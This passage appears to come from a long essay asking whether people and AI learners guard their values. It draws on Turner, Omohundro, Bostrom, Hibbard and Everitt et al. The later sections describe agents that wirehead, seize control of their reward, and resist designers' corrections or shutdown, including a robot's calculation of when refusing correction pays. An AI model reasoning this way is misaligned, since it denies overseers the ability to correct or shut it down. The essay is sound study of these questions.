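Even if Kahan's theory correctly explains how people defend their beliefs, it may not explain how they defend their values. Someone can accept that a gun ban reduces crime and still oppose it because they care more about liberty. In a 2020 study, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood gave Trump's supporters corrections of his false claims. Their factual beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of Trump hardly changed. They could give up the false beliefs because their loyalty to him did not depend on them.

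A belief can also spare a person an uncomfortable choice between values. Someone who cares about both liberty and safety does not have to choose between them if the ban does not reduce crime. Rejecting evidence that it does lets them avoid the choice, but accepting that evidence would not have changed either value. Rejecting the evidence is also not active guarding, because a person can do so without foreseeing any change in what they care about.

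Group identity might still give people a reason to guard some values. A devout woman offered a pill that would end her faith has a social reason to refuse it, because she could lose her congregation too. The experiments with tables don't test this, because no participant was offered a change in what they cared about.

Caring about an outcome can even be a reason not to defend a belief. A mother who wants fewer children to die in shootings has reason to read the table correctly, because she needs to know whether a gun ban would help. If she misreads it to keep agreeing with her friends, she protects her standing with them but may end up supporting a policy that leads to more deaths.

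## Could genes build a guard for values that are learned?

Nobody is born loving a particular farm, faith or political party. If natural selection gave people a tendency to guard such values, genes must somehow protect what each person learns long after birth. The theories about commitment, reputation and group identity explain why such a tendency might have been useful, but not how genes could produce it. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner argued that genes probably can't produce it directly.

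### Turner's argument

Turner started from a problem in AI. Suppose engineers want an AI system to care about trees. After training, the system will represent trees somehow, but beforehand nobody can say which parts of the network will do so, or in what form. The engineers therefore can't write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the system thinks there are. Turner argued that the same difficulty limits what genes can do in the brain:

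1. People learn abstract concepts such as death. These concepts probably form in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, whose detailed connections are probably random at first.
2. The neurons that come to represent a concept therefore differ between people in ways that genes can't settle in advance.
3. An innate circuit that fired when a person thought about death, and only then, would have to connect to those neurons.
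4. So genes probably can't specify such a circuit.

Turner applied this reasoning to many other thoughts, such as noticing that someone is cheating you or that you have already sunk money into a failing project. He also applied it to thoughts about wireheading, which means manipulating one's own reward signals. If he is right, people who refuse to wirehead are probably not responding to an inborn alarm against it. An inborn alarm for the thought "this pill would change what I care about" would face the same difficulty, because that thought is at least as abstract.

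Turner accepted that genes can build circuits that respond to the senses, because the nerve cells carrying signals from the eye are in predictable places. For example, an innate circuit could detect cute faces and trigger reward. He also accepted that genes influence the whole adult brain indirectly, much as engineers influence an AI system by choosing its training method and data.

He concluded that at least one of three claims must be true:

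- Genes can connect innate circuits to learned concepts, and engineers could do something similar in AI systems.
- Genes can do this, but only in a way that engineers can't copy.
- Genes can't directly reach most of the interesting concepts and events in a human mind.

Turner argued for the last claim. He thought that either it or the first would be enormous news for AI alignment.

Turner also considered whether concepts might form in predictable places relative to one another. If the brain learned to detect edges in one area, shapes in the next and people in a third, genes could specify a connection to the third. He replied that the brains of people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit that relied on position would miss their concept of a person, and they would lack whatever concern for others it normally produced. Since blind people do care about others, Turner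 inferred that the circuit either does not exist or does not matter much. One reader objected that differences in brain anatomy may reveal little about how the brain represents a concept. The example also counts only against circuits that depend on position.

Turner first put the chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about people at below 4%. After talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he gave about 8% to a broader claim, that genes have access to several interesting mental events. He lowered this to 3% in August 2022, partly because of the psychologist Daniel Lehrman's 1950s criticism of theories of instinct. The biologist Konrad Lorenz had called pecking in chicks innate, but Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements chicks make inside the egg.

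In October 2024, Turner raised his estimate to 30% after researchers developed gradient routing, a way of training a neural network so that chosen parts of it learn chosen things. If genes can do something similar in the cortex, some concepts might form in roughly predictable places. These numbers are guesses, but Turner no longer thinks the possibility is remote.

### Imprinting

Genes may not need to locate a learned concept if they can influence how it forms. In filial imprinting, a young bird learns to recognise and follow its mother. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes an innate preference that works alongside this learning. Chicks that have never seen a hen prefer to approach a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the presumed ancestor of chickens. When researchers took the model apart and rearranged the pieces, they found the chicks were responding to the head and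 neck. Later work narrowed this to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth. The preference is crude, because chicks will also approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, a predator.

Chicks learn the details of what they imprint on. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* (2021) reports that chicks can develop a preference for a conspicuous object after seeing it for only 15 minutes, and that the preference is stronger if they were already inclined to approach such objects. According to McCabe's *Filial Imprinting* (2026), chicks exposed to one stuffed jungle fowl for more than three hours can distinguish it from another with similar plumage.

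The innate preference and the learning depend on different mechanisms. When researchers damaged a small region of the forebrain, chicks lost their learned preference for a coloured box or cylinder, but only part of their preference for a stuffed fowl. A drug that impairs imprinting leaves the innate preference intact. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* (2024) links the innate preferences to a separate network of brain areas involved in social behaviour.

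Steven Byrnes, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, suggests how a crude innate detector could train a learned one in a gosling:

1. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a simple visual system in the midbrain responds to anything that looks roughly like a mother.
2. Its signal trains a second circuit to respond to whatever the gosling is seeing at that moment.
3. When this period ends, the training stops and the second circuit keeps its settings.
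4. The second circuit sends its output along a fixed pathway to the innate reward system, which rewards the gosling for staying near its mother or planning to.

In this sketch, genes determine where the second circuit sends its output, but what activates it depends on experience. Genes can therefore make a gosling care about its own mother without specifying what she looks like. Byrnes offers this as a plausible illustration and says he has not studied the imprinting literature deeply.

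Byrnes's third step would also keep the attachment stable, but only as passive persistence, because the circuit would simply have stopped learning.

Real birds are less rigid. In one experiment, chicks that had imprinted on a blue or green ball came to prefer a ball of the other colour after long exposure to it. In later studies, however, chicks tended to return to their first attachment over time. In a 2019 review, McCabe explains that imprinting can end the period in which new attachments form easily, because chicks start to avoid unfamiliar objects. By avoiding them, a chick misses experiences that could have changed its attachment. This resembles guarding, but the chick needs no concept of its own values.

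Imprinting may have a human parallel. Newborns tend to look at face-like patterns, and psychologists have proposed that this innate tendency helps newborns learn individual faces. A baby can recognize its mother by her face and voice, but being cheated has no particular look or sound. Turner and Pope accept that innate circuits can respond to visible cues, so they don't regard imprinting as a counterexample. Turner asked his critics what crude signal could reliably train a detector for cheating. He found every candidate he could think of implausible.

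One critic answered that innate detectors can build on one another. Jealousy might begin with attraction to a particular person and then attach to signs that this person is interested in someone else, such as eye contact, smiles and laughter. The critic also pointed out that people get angry at inanimate objects, such as a jammed drawer. A drawer can't cheat anyone, which suggests that anger has a crude trigger, much as a gosling can imprint on a boot and follow it. But people might also get angry at objects because they have learned that anger often gets results.

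### Bodily signals and innate examples

Innate circuits might also reach learned concepts through the body. In a later review of Turner's essay, a critic argued that animals had circuits for controlling hunger, fear and other bodily states long before they had a cortex, which evolved partly to predict those states. When a person learns what a weapon is, they also learn to predict fear, so just imagining an armed stranger can set off the old fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this and that genes may have more access than he had supposed, but he asked for evidence that their access extends to abstract concepts.

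Byrnes describes a similar way that an innate system could detect other people's feelings. A circuit that has learned to predict a flinch when someone is about to punch you will also respond weakly when you see someone punch another person, because the two thoughts activate some of the same neurons. This response gives the innate system a signal related to what the other person is feeling, which could trigger pity, envy or guilt. Byrnes notices that he feels guiltiest when he imagines a friend's disappointment. If other people are like him, a woman who thinks about breaking a promise might feel guilty as soon as she pictures her friend's face, even though no gene specifies what a promise is.

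Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* reports some support for Byrnes's general picture of the brain, in which innate systems train a learner. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes thinks most of the innate machinery is. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that send signals to different parts of the brain's learning centre. These findings make complex innate teaching signals more plausible, but they don't show that any of the signals concern a person's values. According to the article, Byrnes has not worked out the details of the social circuits he proposes.

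A third possibility is that the brain identifies a concept by which neurons respond to a few innate examples. Another critic imagined that genes encode a handful of images of trees, and that an innate circuit later connects to whichever neurons respond to them most strongly. The brain might similarly identify death as whatever follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act. The examples need only be roughly right, so this could work even in cultures with different beliefs about ghosts.

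Turner thought genes could build such a guard in principle, but that it was unlikely to work in practice. A defender of his argument added that children often have to be told that death is bad, whereas an innate aversion should appear as soon as they understand what death is. People may be averse to death because they realise it would prevent them from getting other things they care about. The defender also said he would hate to have his arm turned into a balloon animal, a threat evolution is unlikely to have prepared him for.

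Value change is a harder case than death for all these replies. Illness and injury have visible signs, but a drug that will change someone's values might look like any other drug. For natural selection to produce an alarm specific to value change, many of our ancestors would also have had to foresee such changes and benefit from refusing them.

### The dispute between Miller and Pope

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to Turner's argument in October 2022. If genes could not shape complex values because they cannot scan an adult brain, Miller argued, they could not shape a spine or a retina either. Genes don't need to examine an adult organ to build it. Genetic variants produce slightly different organs, and the variants that work best spread.

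Pope replied that the argument was about which mechanisms genes can use, not whether they influence values. This answers the comparison with the retina, because retinas develop in much the same way in everyone, while concepts depend on what each person experiences. But Miller's point about selection still has some force, because trial and error over many generations might have produced a connection that no engineer would think of.

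Miller also objected to shard theory, Pope and Turner's account of how simple innate rewards and experience together produce values. He considered it too close to the idea that the mind starts as a blank slate. He cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, in which genetic differences accounted for an average of 49% of the variation. For some traits, the genetic share grows with age; for intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller thought the genetic share should shrink with age if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience did the rest.

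Pope answered that he already expected genes to account for about half of the variation in values. Innate rewards influence people throughout their lives, so the effects can accumulate. He compared this to an artificial reinforcement learner, which acts at random at first but increasingly reflects its reward function as it trains. Byrnes gave the example of a girl with an innate leaning towards authoritarian ideas. If she never meets such ideas at home, the leaning may show only when she is an adult.

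Miller also cited brain scans that show genetic influences throughout the cortex. Pope thought these were compatible with his view, because genes can affect the general pattern of connections while learning fills in most of the details. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can store 6 billion bits. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, so recording even one bit about each would take about 17,000 times that, and most of the detail must therefore come from elsewhere. But this does not rule out an innate guard, since one circuit might take very little information to specify.

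Miller replied that genes rely on regular features of the environment. Lungs need air to develop properly, but it would be odd to say they learn their structure from the air. He worried that researchers who call a trait learned stop asking what it evolved to do. Lehrman had made the opposite complaint, that calling a trait innate leads researchers to stop asking how it develops.

### What twin studies can and cannot show

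Miller was right that values are heritable. *Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed every published twin study of values, including concern for others, self-enhancement, openness to change and conservation. In most studies, identical twins had more similar values than fraternal twins. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. Shared family environment generally had weaker effects, while experiences that twins did not share contributed to every value.

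Heritability, as Barlow (2019) explains, is a proportion of the variation in a population. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest estimate is therefore

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If the correlation for some value is 0.5 between identical twins and 0.3 between fraternal twins, its heritability is 0.4. This assumes, among other things, that identical twins do not have more similar upbringings than fraternal twins.

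A heritability of 40% for religious devotion means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in devotion within a particular population, not that 40% of a person's devotion comes from their genes. The figure can change even if nobody's genes do. Suppose genetic differences contribute 4 units of variation and differences in experience contribute 6. If people's experiences become more alike, so that those differences contribute only 2 units, heritability rises from 40% to 67%.

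High heritability also doesn't imply a dedicated mechanism. In 1986, Nicholas Martin and colleagues found that attitudes to pyjama parties, nudist camps and computerised music were heritable. Humans surely didn't evolve a mechanism for judging pyjama parties, but genes that affect how sociable people are could explain the finding.

Conversely, a mechanism that everyone shares may not show up in twin studies. Genes are the reason people have two legs, but most differences in the number of legs come from accidents, so the heritability of leg number is close to zero. Similarly, if everyone had the same innate guard for their values, it would not make identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. Twin studies therefore neither support nor rule out such a guard.

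These studies also don't measure how strongly people guard their values. Two sisters might both rate tradition 6 out of 7, even if only one of them would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about it. Researchers could ask twins whether they would accept such changes, but even if refusal proved heritable, it might reflect general caution.

In a small experiment reported in *Attitude heritability, attitude change and physiological responsivity*, Tesser, Whitaker and colleagues (1998) asked 34 people to write essays against attitudes of either high or low heritability. The more heritable attitudes changed less, which suggests that heritability and resistance to change are related. Schwab (2014) notes Tesser's suggestion that heritability may affect attitudes much as importance and commitment do.

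The experiment was very small and used the same kind of essay task as the dissonance studies. Even if the result is sound, a guard isn't needed to explain it. Someone who finds crowds unpleasant by temperament may write a persuasive essay praising parties and still dislike the next one just as much. The innate discomfort would keep restoring the attitude, even if the person had no foresight or wish to protect it.

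### How guarding could be both evolved and learned

Genes might therefore supply emotions, rewards and tendencies to notice certain things, and guarding could develop from these as a person learns. Genes would not need to specify a circuit that detects threats to the person's values. Each of the three evolutionary theories has a version in which guarding develops this way.

| Theory | What genes might supply | What each person would learn |
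|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Anger and guilt with simple triggers | What counts as a promise or an unfair offer |
| Reputation | Pleasure in approval and discomfort at disapproval | Which changes of mind other people punish |
| Group identity | Comfort among familiar people and distress at exclusion | Which beliefs and values mark the group |

In the reputation version, for example, the innate part could be what Byrnes calls "Approval Reward", a reward people get when others approve of them or when they imagine that approval.

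These versions are more plausible than an inborn reluctance to change any value, because they need only signals that innate circuits can probably detect. They also make narrower predictions. For example, a woman who guarded her values only because she wanted approval would have little reason to protect a secret love of chess.

Even if people guard their values partly because they evolved to enjoy approval, the guarding itself need not be an adaptation. Pleasure in approval might have spread because it helped children learn from adults or made people better at cooperating, with resistance to value change as a by-product.

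An AI system trained without similar rewards would lack one possible source of human guarding. But the man can want to keep his arm without a special instinct against balloon animals, as long as he cares about things he does with his arm and foresees that he could no longer do them. A parent who refuses the pill may be reasoning the same way about their love for their children.

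## Would any learner that values outcomes guard its values?

If the parent refuses the pill only because of how it would affect the children, any learner that cared about what happens in the world could have a similar reason to guard its values. It would only have to foresee how a change to itself would affect what it cared about.

This explanation depends on two claims. The first is that learning from reward can make a creature care about something other than reward. The second, which AI researchers call goal preservation, is that an agent with a goal has reason to keep it.

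### How reward could lead to refusing reward

Alex Turner defends the claim about learning in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He imagines a trainer who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each reward strengthens whatever led the robot to put the trash away, such as a tendency to reach for trash when it sees some.
2. After enough training, these tendencies work together in many situations and steer the robot towards a tidy room.
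3. The robot discovers that the button delivers reward and considers pressing it.
4. It predicts that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press, until it stopped putting trash away.
5. By its present values, that future is worse, so it leaves the button alone.

Someone who has learned to care about dogs can foresee that they would neglect the dogs if they spent their life stimulating their own reward system. Turner thinks "this is why people usually don't wirehead". He called this explanation his best current model but did not test it.

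If the robot bumped into the button early in training, before it could predict the consequences, the reward would make it more likely to press the button again. Turner's answer is to keep the button out of reach until the robot understands it, just as parents should keep cocaine out of the crib. So on his account, learners become protected against wireheading only once they have other values and enough foresight.

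Turner accepts that a learner who already thinks about reward can come to care about it. He thinks some people care strongly about reward, but expects it to be a secondary motive in most intelligent learners. He asks why anyone would expect a robot to start thinking about reward early in training any more than about the blue walls of its workroom.

But reward, unlike blue walls, is present in every task. A robot trained only to pick up trash might learn to care about trash. If it were also trained to solve mazes and write sonnets, thinking about reward could help with all three tasks, while thinking about trash would help with only one. Turner acknowledged this possibility but replied that such training also favours agents that simply do each rewarded activity.

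Turner weakened another part of the argument in November 2022. The essay had claimed that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He decided that this was not generally true of the training methods he was discussing, and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. This makes it less certain what the learner ends up caring about, because many motives can produce the same action.

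### Planners that pursue reward

In a later note, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, but "model-free" describes only the training method. A network trained this way may still learn to make predictions. Turner's robot, for example, has to predict what the button would do to it.

The argument is weaker for an agent designed to predict how much reward each plan would bring and choose the plan with the most. Turner accepts that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of such an agent that no real computer could run, would seize control of its reward and kill people to keep that control. He considers this irrelevant in practice because he doesn't know of any real training method that produces something like AIXI.

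Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, summarises an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that does not depend on the details of AIXI. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it likes, including the highest possible reward of 1 at every step. Let P be how confident the agent is that the box exists, and r the average reward it would earn honestly if the box does exist. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box if

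P > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.8, the agent uses the box once it is more than about 83% sure that the box exists. It can become surer by exploring. Hibbard notes that this argument is not a complete proof.

A planner can avoid the box if it cares about the world rather than about its observations. In a 2008 talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the example of a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register (*AGI-08 Talk*, transcript, Omohundro, 2009). If the robot's goal is to maximize this number, it can just change the number, but doing so achieves nothing if its goal is to win games of chess.

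Hibbard's solution is to have the agent judge outcomes by its model of the world. When his dogs are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their happiness, not the sight of them. Watching a film doesn't change what he believes about the dogs.

In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent earns a point whenever its action matches the next state of a switch. By watching the switch, it can predict the state correctly on three steps out of four and guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.875 points. If it feeds itself false observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it has a reason to keep watching. If the switch followed a perfectly predictable pattern, the agent would no longer have this reason once it had learned the pattern.

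Whether a planner seeks reward therefore depends on how it judges the futures it predicts. The experience machine studies suggest that people judge futures partly by what happens in the world and partly by how they would feel.

### The argument for goal preservation

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is to protect their utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome by how desirable it is. Suppose an agent loves books and an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. It will then destroy the books it used to protect, so adopting the new goal is a terrible mistake by the standard of its original one.

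In his talk, Omohundro listed three exceptions. An agent might have a strange goal that refers to its own utility function, such as wanting that function to equal zero. It might delete part of its utility function to save memory if it never expects to use that part. Or it might start to value revenge, and let others see this, to deter them from harming it.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the same tendency "goal-content integrity". He limited it to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. A man who wants to cure a disease should give up a line of research that isn't working, but he has reason to resist losing his desire for a cure.

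Bostrom also gave reasons why an agent might change its final goals. For example, if nobody trusts it to keep a bargain, it could gain by coming to value keeping its promises and letting others verify the change. In the commitment theory, people keep their values stable so that others will trust them, but an agent that can edit itself might change its values to gain that trust.

People seem to protect their values less than this argument predicts. Bostrom observes that we often let our values drift, perhaps because we don't know exactly what they are. Some apparent changes may therefore be discoveries about what we already cared about. But he thinks people also knowingly accept real changes. For example, a couple who don't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. They might already want to become people who love a child, or they might want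 the experience of parenthood and accept the new love as part of it.

It is also unclear whether people have a utility function to protect. Omohundro argued that agents with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could waste all their money travelling in circles. He expected this pressure to make agents more consistent over time. Bostrom replied that an agent has little to lose from inconsistent beliefs if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them. If people never become fully consistent, the mathematical results about goal preservation will describe them only roughly.

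### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard proved a version of the argument for an idealised agent. At each step, the agent chooses both an action and a policy, which is the rule it will use to choose its next action and policy. It judges a policy π by

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′)

Here h is everything that has happened so far, u(h) is how desirable that is, a′ is the action that π selects, and π′ is the policy that π selects for the next step. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later outcomes count for less.

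The agent's current policy already makes the best available choice in every situation, as judged by u. Another policy could do strictly better only by making a better choice in some future situation, which is impossible. Hibbard concluded that the agent will keep its policy, and therefore won't change its utility function either.

The proof assumes three things:

- The discount stays constant. If the agent cared much more about today than tomorrow, but cared about two days next year almost equally, its present and future selves could disagree about what to do next year. It might then want to bind its future self.
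- The environment can't read or alter the agent's program. If other agents could read it, they might treat the agent better after it adopted a new goal, as in the examples of revenge and promises.
- The agent changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better. Without this assumption, it might switch between policies that it considered equally good.

The proof also assumes that the agent uses the same u to judge every future, including futures in which the agent has changed. This assumption is the most relevant to people, because someone who judged the pill by how content they would be afterwards would take it.

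### Three ways to judge a change

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) compared three kinds of agent that judge changes to themselves differently. A hedonistic agent judges each future by the values it would have then. An ignorant agent judges each future by its present values, but assumes that changing itself won't affect what it does. A realistic agent also uses its present values, but correctly predicts how it would act after the change.

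Suppose a robot expects to clear 100 pieces of litter from a park and cares only about how many it clears. It could instead wirehead, after which it would clear none but would be as satisfied as if it had cleared 1,000.

| Agent | Value of carrying on | Value of wireheading | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 1,000 | Wireheads |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 100 | 0 | Refuses |

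All three robots start out caring about litter, but only the realistic one guards that value. Everitt and colleagues proved a general result about each kind of agent.

A hedonistic agent maximizes its total score by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome the highest possible score. If that score is 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the total is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, whatever happens in the world. An agent that expected to earn 0.5 per step by playing chess would total only 5. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how it would behave afterwards, so foresight alone does not make an agent guard its values.

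Ignorant agents are indifferent to changing themselves. The proof assumes that neither their values nor their possible policies depend on the record of past changes. Such an agent could wreck its own goals by accident, because it sees no difference between keeping them and losing them.

A realistic agent may rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but not in a way that makes it worse at achieving its original goal. If it starts with the best policy by its original values, every policy it later adopts will do equally well by those values. This result requires that the agent's beliefs and original values not depend on the record of past changes, and it covers only situations that the agent's own choices actually lead to. Everitt and colleagues improved on Hibbard's proof by allowing the agent to choose freely between equally good policies.

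These agents are far more capable than any real one. Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agents know exactly how each action would change them and can make any change at any time. They also considered only changes that an agent makes to itself, not changes made by others. They do say that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal, but that is an informal extension of the proof.

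They identified another problem that resembles a human one. If designers intend an agent's values to change as it learns, a realistic agent will want to stop learning, because the later values are worse by the standard of its present ones. Similarly, a student who is certain of her faith might avoid a course that could weaken it. Hibbard describes an alternative proposed by Daniel Dewey, in which the agent starts unsure which of several utility functions is right and learns how much weight to give each, so it has a reason to keep learning. A student who goes to university to find out what matters to her may be in a similar position.

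### Guarding a value and wanting reward

The results also show that a reward maximiser could resist changes to its values, a possibility that the argument from people to machines leaves out. If it judged the future by its present desire for reward, it would refuse a modification that made it care about litter, because caring about litter would lead it to collect less reward.

An agent that guards its utility function would still wirehead if it could. Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" only for interfering with the reward or evidence an agent receives, which they distinguish from changing its utility function. They note that their proof doesn't rule out a chess agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened. In Turner's example, wireheading would also change the robot's values, because pressing the button would train the robot to care about pressing it.

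So a refusal to wirehead suggests that a person cares about something besides reward, but it doesn't show that reward maximisers would be easy to change. Quintin Pope made a related point in a comment that Turner included in his essay. An AI system that didn't want to press the button might still want to control it, so that nobody could use the button to change the system's values in ways the system wouldn't endorse.

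### When accepting a change is the better option

An agent that values outcomes does not have to resist every change. Suppose the litter robot's owner plans to correct it so that it avoids disturbing nesting birds. The corrected robot would clear only 90 pieces. If the robot could keep its present goal at no risk, it would refuse, because 100 is more than 90. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the owner will shut it down for refusing, in which case it will clear nothing. Refusing is then worth

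0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

The robot accepts the correction because 90 is more than 80. It still judges by its present values, and by those values a small change is better than the risk of being shut down.

More generally, if K is the number of pieces the corrected robot would clear and p is the chance of shutdown, the robot should accept when

K > 100(1 − p)

If K is 90, the robot accepts the correction when the chance of shutdown is above 10%. If the correction would make it stop caring about litter at all, K is 0, and it should refuse unless shutdown is certain. The same robot can therefore accept small corrections and resist large ones.

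The robot might even welcome a change to its values. Suppose the city would let it into a second park with 60 more pieces of litter, but only if it came to care about flower beds, which would make it leave 10 pieces behind. It would then clear 150 pieces instead of 100, so it has a reason to accept the change. Bostrom had this kind of bargain in mind.

Most agents also care about more than one thing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that even if self-preservation helps an agent achieve one of its goals, it does not follow that it helps achieve all of them taken together. The same objection applies to goal preservation. If the litter robot valued following its owner's instructions as much as 15 pieces of litter, accepting the correction would be worth 105, and the robot would accept it without any threat.

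People often face similar choices. A father might accept a medicine that slightly dulls his feelings for his children if he would otherwise risk dying while they are young. A woman who loves both her work and her family might be glad to care a little less about work. Neither choice would show a failure to guard their values, because they would be using some of their values to decide whether to change others. This also makes the explanation harder to test, since researchers would need to know everything a person cares about to predict which changes that person would refuse.

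### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because this helps it achieve them. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to apply to agents with almost any goal.

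Suppose the litter robot gives up its goal on Monday night and leaves the litter where it is on Tuesday. On Monday, it has not yet failed to clear any litter it could have cleared. On Tuesday, it no longer has the goal, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. According to Southan and his co-authors, the robot never lacks a required means to a goal it has at the time.

Some philosophers think that giving up an end can be a way of becoming rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* considers someone who has an end but does not intend to take the means they believe it requires. On the wide-scope view, they can become coherent by intending the means, dropping the end or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. For example, a man who wants to run a marathon but refuses to train can resolve the conflict by giving up on the marathon.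 Critics object that these solutions are not equally rational, since it would be odd for him to resolve the conflict by deciding that marathons require no training.

The obvious reply to Southan and his co-authors is that the robot makes its mistake on Monday night, when it still wants a clean park and knows that the park will stay dirty if it gives up the goal. Giving up the goal would prevent Tuesday's cleaning, just as throwing away its only litter picker would.

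Southan and colleagues answer that dropping a goal is different from throwing away a litter picker. If the robot throws away its tool, on Tuesday it will still want to clear the litter but won't be able to. If it drops the goal, the litter will stay, but that won't frustrate anything the robot wants at the time. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. They deny only that an agent must keep its goal to be means-rational, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals.

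Their critics respond that an agent can be irrational without ever experiencing failure. It is irrational if it chooses not to take a step that it knows is necessary for something it wants, and on Monday night, keeping the goal is such a step.

The critics have the better argument about agents that care how the future turns out. The realistic agents described by Everitt and colleagues use their present values to compare the future in which they keep a goal with the future in which they drop it. For the robot, dropping the goal scores 0 and keeping it scores 100. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires and found that instrumental rationality biases their choices towards preserving those desires.

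But the timing problem does show that having a goal is not enough to make an agent guard it. The robot must want the park to be clean on Tuesday whether or not it still cares about litter then. An agent that instead wanted to satisfy whatever goals it had at the time would lose nothing by giving up an old one.

People have both kinds of wants. A hungry man wants dinner, but if his hunger goes away for some harmless reason, he doesn't regret missing the meal. A child who loves collecting stickers isn't making a mistake by growing out of it, unless the child also wanted to have stickers as an adult. The parent's love is different, because the parent wants the children to be looked after even if the parent stops caring about them. This may be partly why people guard some values fiercely and let others fade.

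Whether the woman should take a pill that would replace her secret love of chess depends on what she values about the game. If she mainly values the enjoyment, she can take the pill without giving up anything she cares about. If she thinks chess is worth playing for its own sake, she should refuse. Researchers would therefore have to find out what she values about chess before treating her choice as evidence about whether people evolved to guard their values.

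### When a learner would actively guard its values

Everitt and colleagues concluded that goal preservation works only if an agent can anticipate the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function. Together with the timing problem, this suggests four conditions for an agent to actively guard its values.

| Condition | What the litter robot needs | What happens without it |
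|---|---|---|
| Foresight | To predict that wireheading would leave litter in the park | It sees no reason to refuse |
| A model of itself | To know that what it does later depends on what it cares about later | It is indifferent, like the ignorant agent |
| Concern for future outcomes | To want the park clean later, even if it has stopped caring by then | It lets the goal go without objecting |
| Judgment by present values | To rate the wireheaded future by litter cleared, not by later satisfaction | It wireheads, like the hedonistic agent |

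An agent that meets all four conditions has a reason to guard its values, but it may still accept a change if the alternative is worse or if another of its values favours the change. An agent that fails one of the conditions may still keep the same values for a long time through passive persistence, but foreseeing their loss won't lead it to protect them.

Adults meet these conditions some of the time. They can usually predict what heroin would do to them, but they may not foresee slower changes. They can also judge a change by how satisfied they will be later instead of by their present values. For example, a woman who moves abroad for a job may reassure herself that she will soon stop missing her friends, even though she now cares about being there for them.

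None of the four conditions is unique to humans, but reinforcement learning does not guarantee them. The mouse could learn to expect cheese after a sound just by predicting reward, without any idea of what it would be like to stop wanting cheese. So learning to care about outcomes is not quite enough to produce the active guarding that step 4 of the argument from people to machines requires. The learner must also understand how its values affect what it does.

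Natural selection could have given humans this understanding because it helped with something else, such as planning a hunt or predicting what a rival would do. Guarding values would then be a by-product of foresight, and a machine that acquired the same kind of foresight in another way could guard its values too.

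## Do human social drives weaken guarding instead of causing it?

Adults often let their values change even when they can foresee the change. Steven Byrnes thinks an innate social drive explains why. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he argues that a planning agent guards its goals by default, but that people are unusually relaxed about changing theirs because they want to have desires that others would admire. Theories about commitment, reputation and group identity take the opposite view, that social life is the reason people guard their values.

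### How Approval Reward works

Byrnes believes the brain has dozens of innate rewards, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. The one he calls Approval Reward responds to how other people seem to feel about us. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. A man talking to Zoe feels good if she looks pleased and bad if she looks annoyed. The effect is larger if he likes her and the encounter seems important, so he cares most about the opinions of friends and people he admires. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) attributes this reward to the same brain circuit as sympathy for friends and pleasure in an enemy's misfortune.

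Imagined approval can feel good too. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans can enjoy wearing them alone by picturing his friends' reaction. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes guesses that some people imagine approval like this as often as 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

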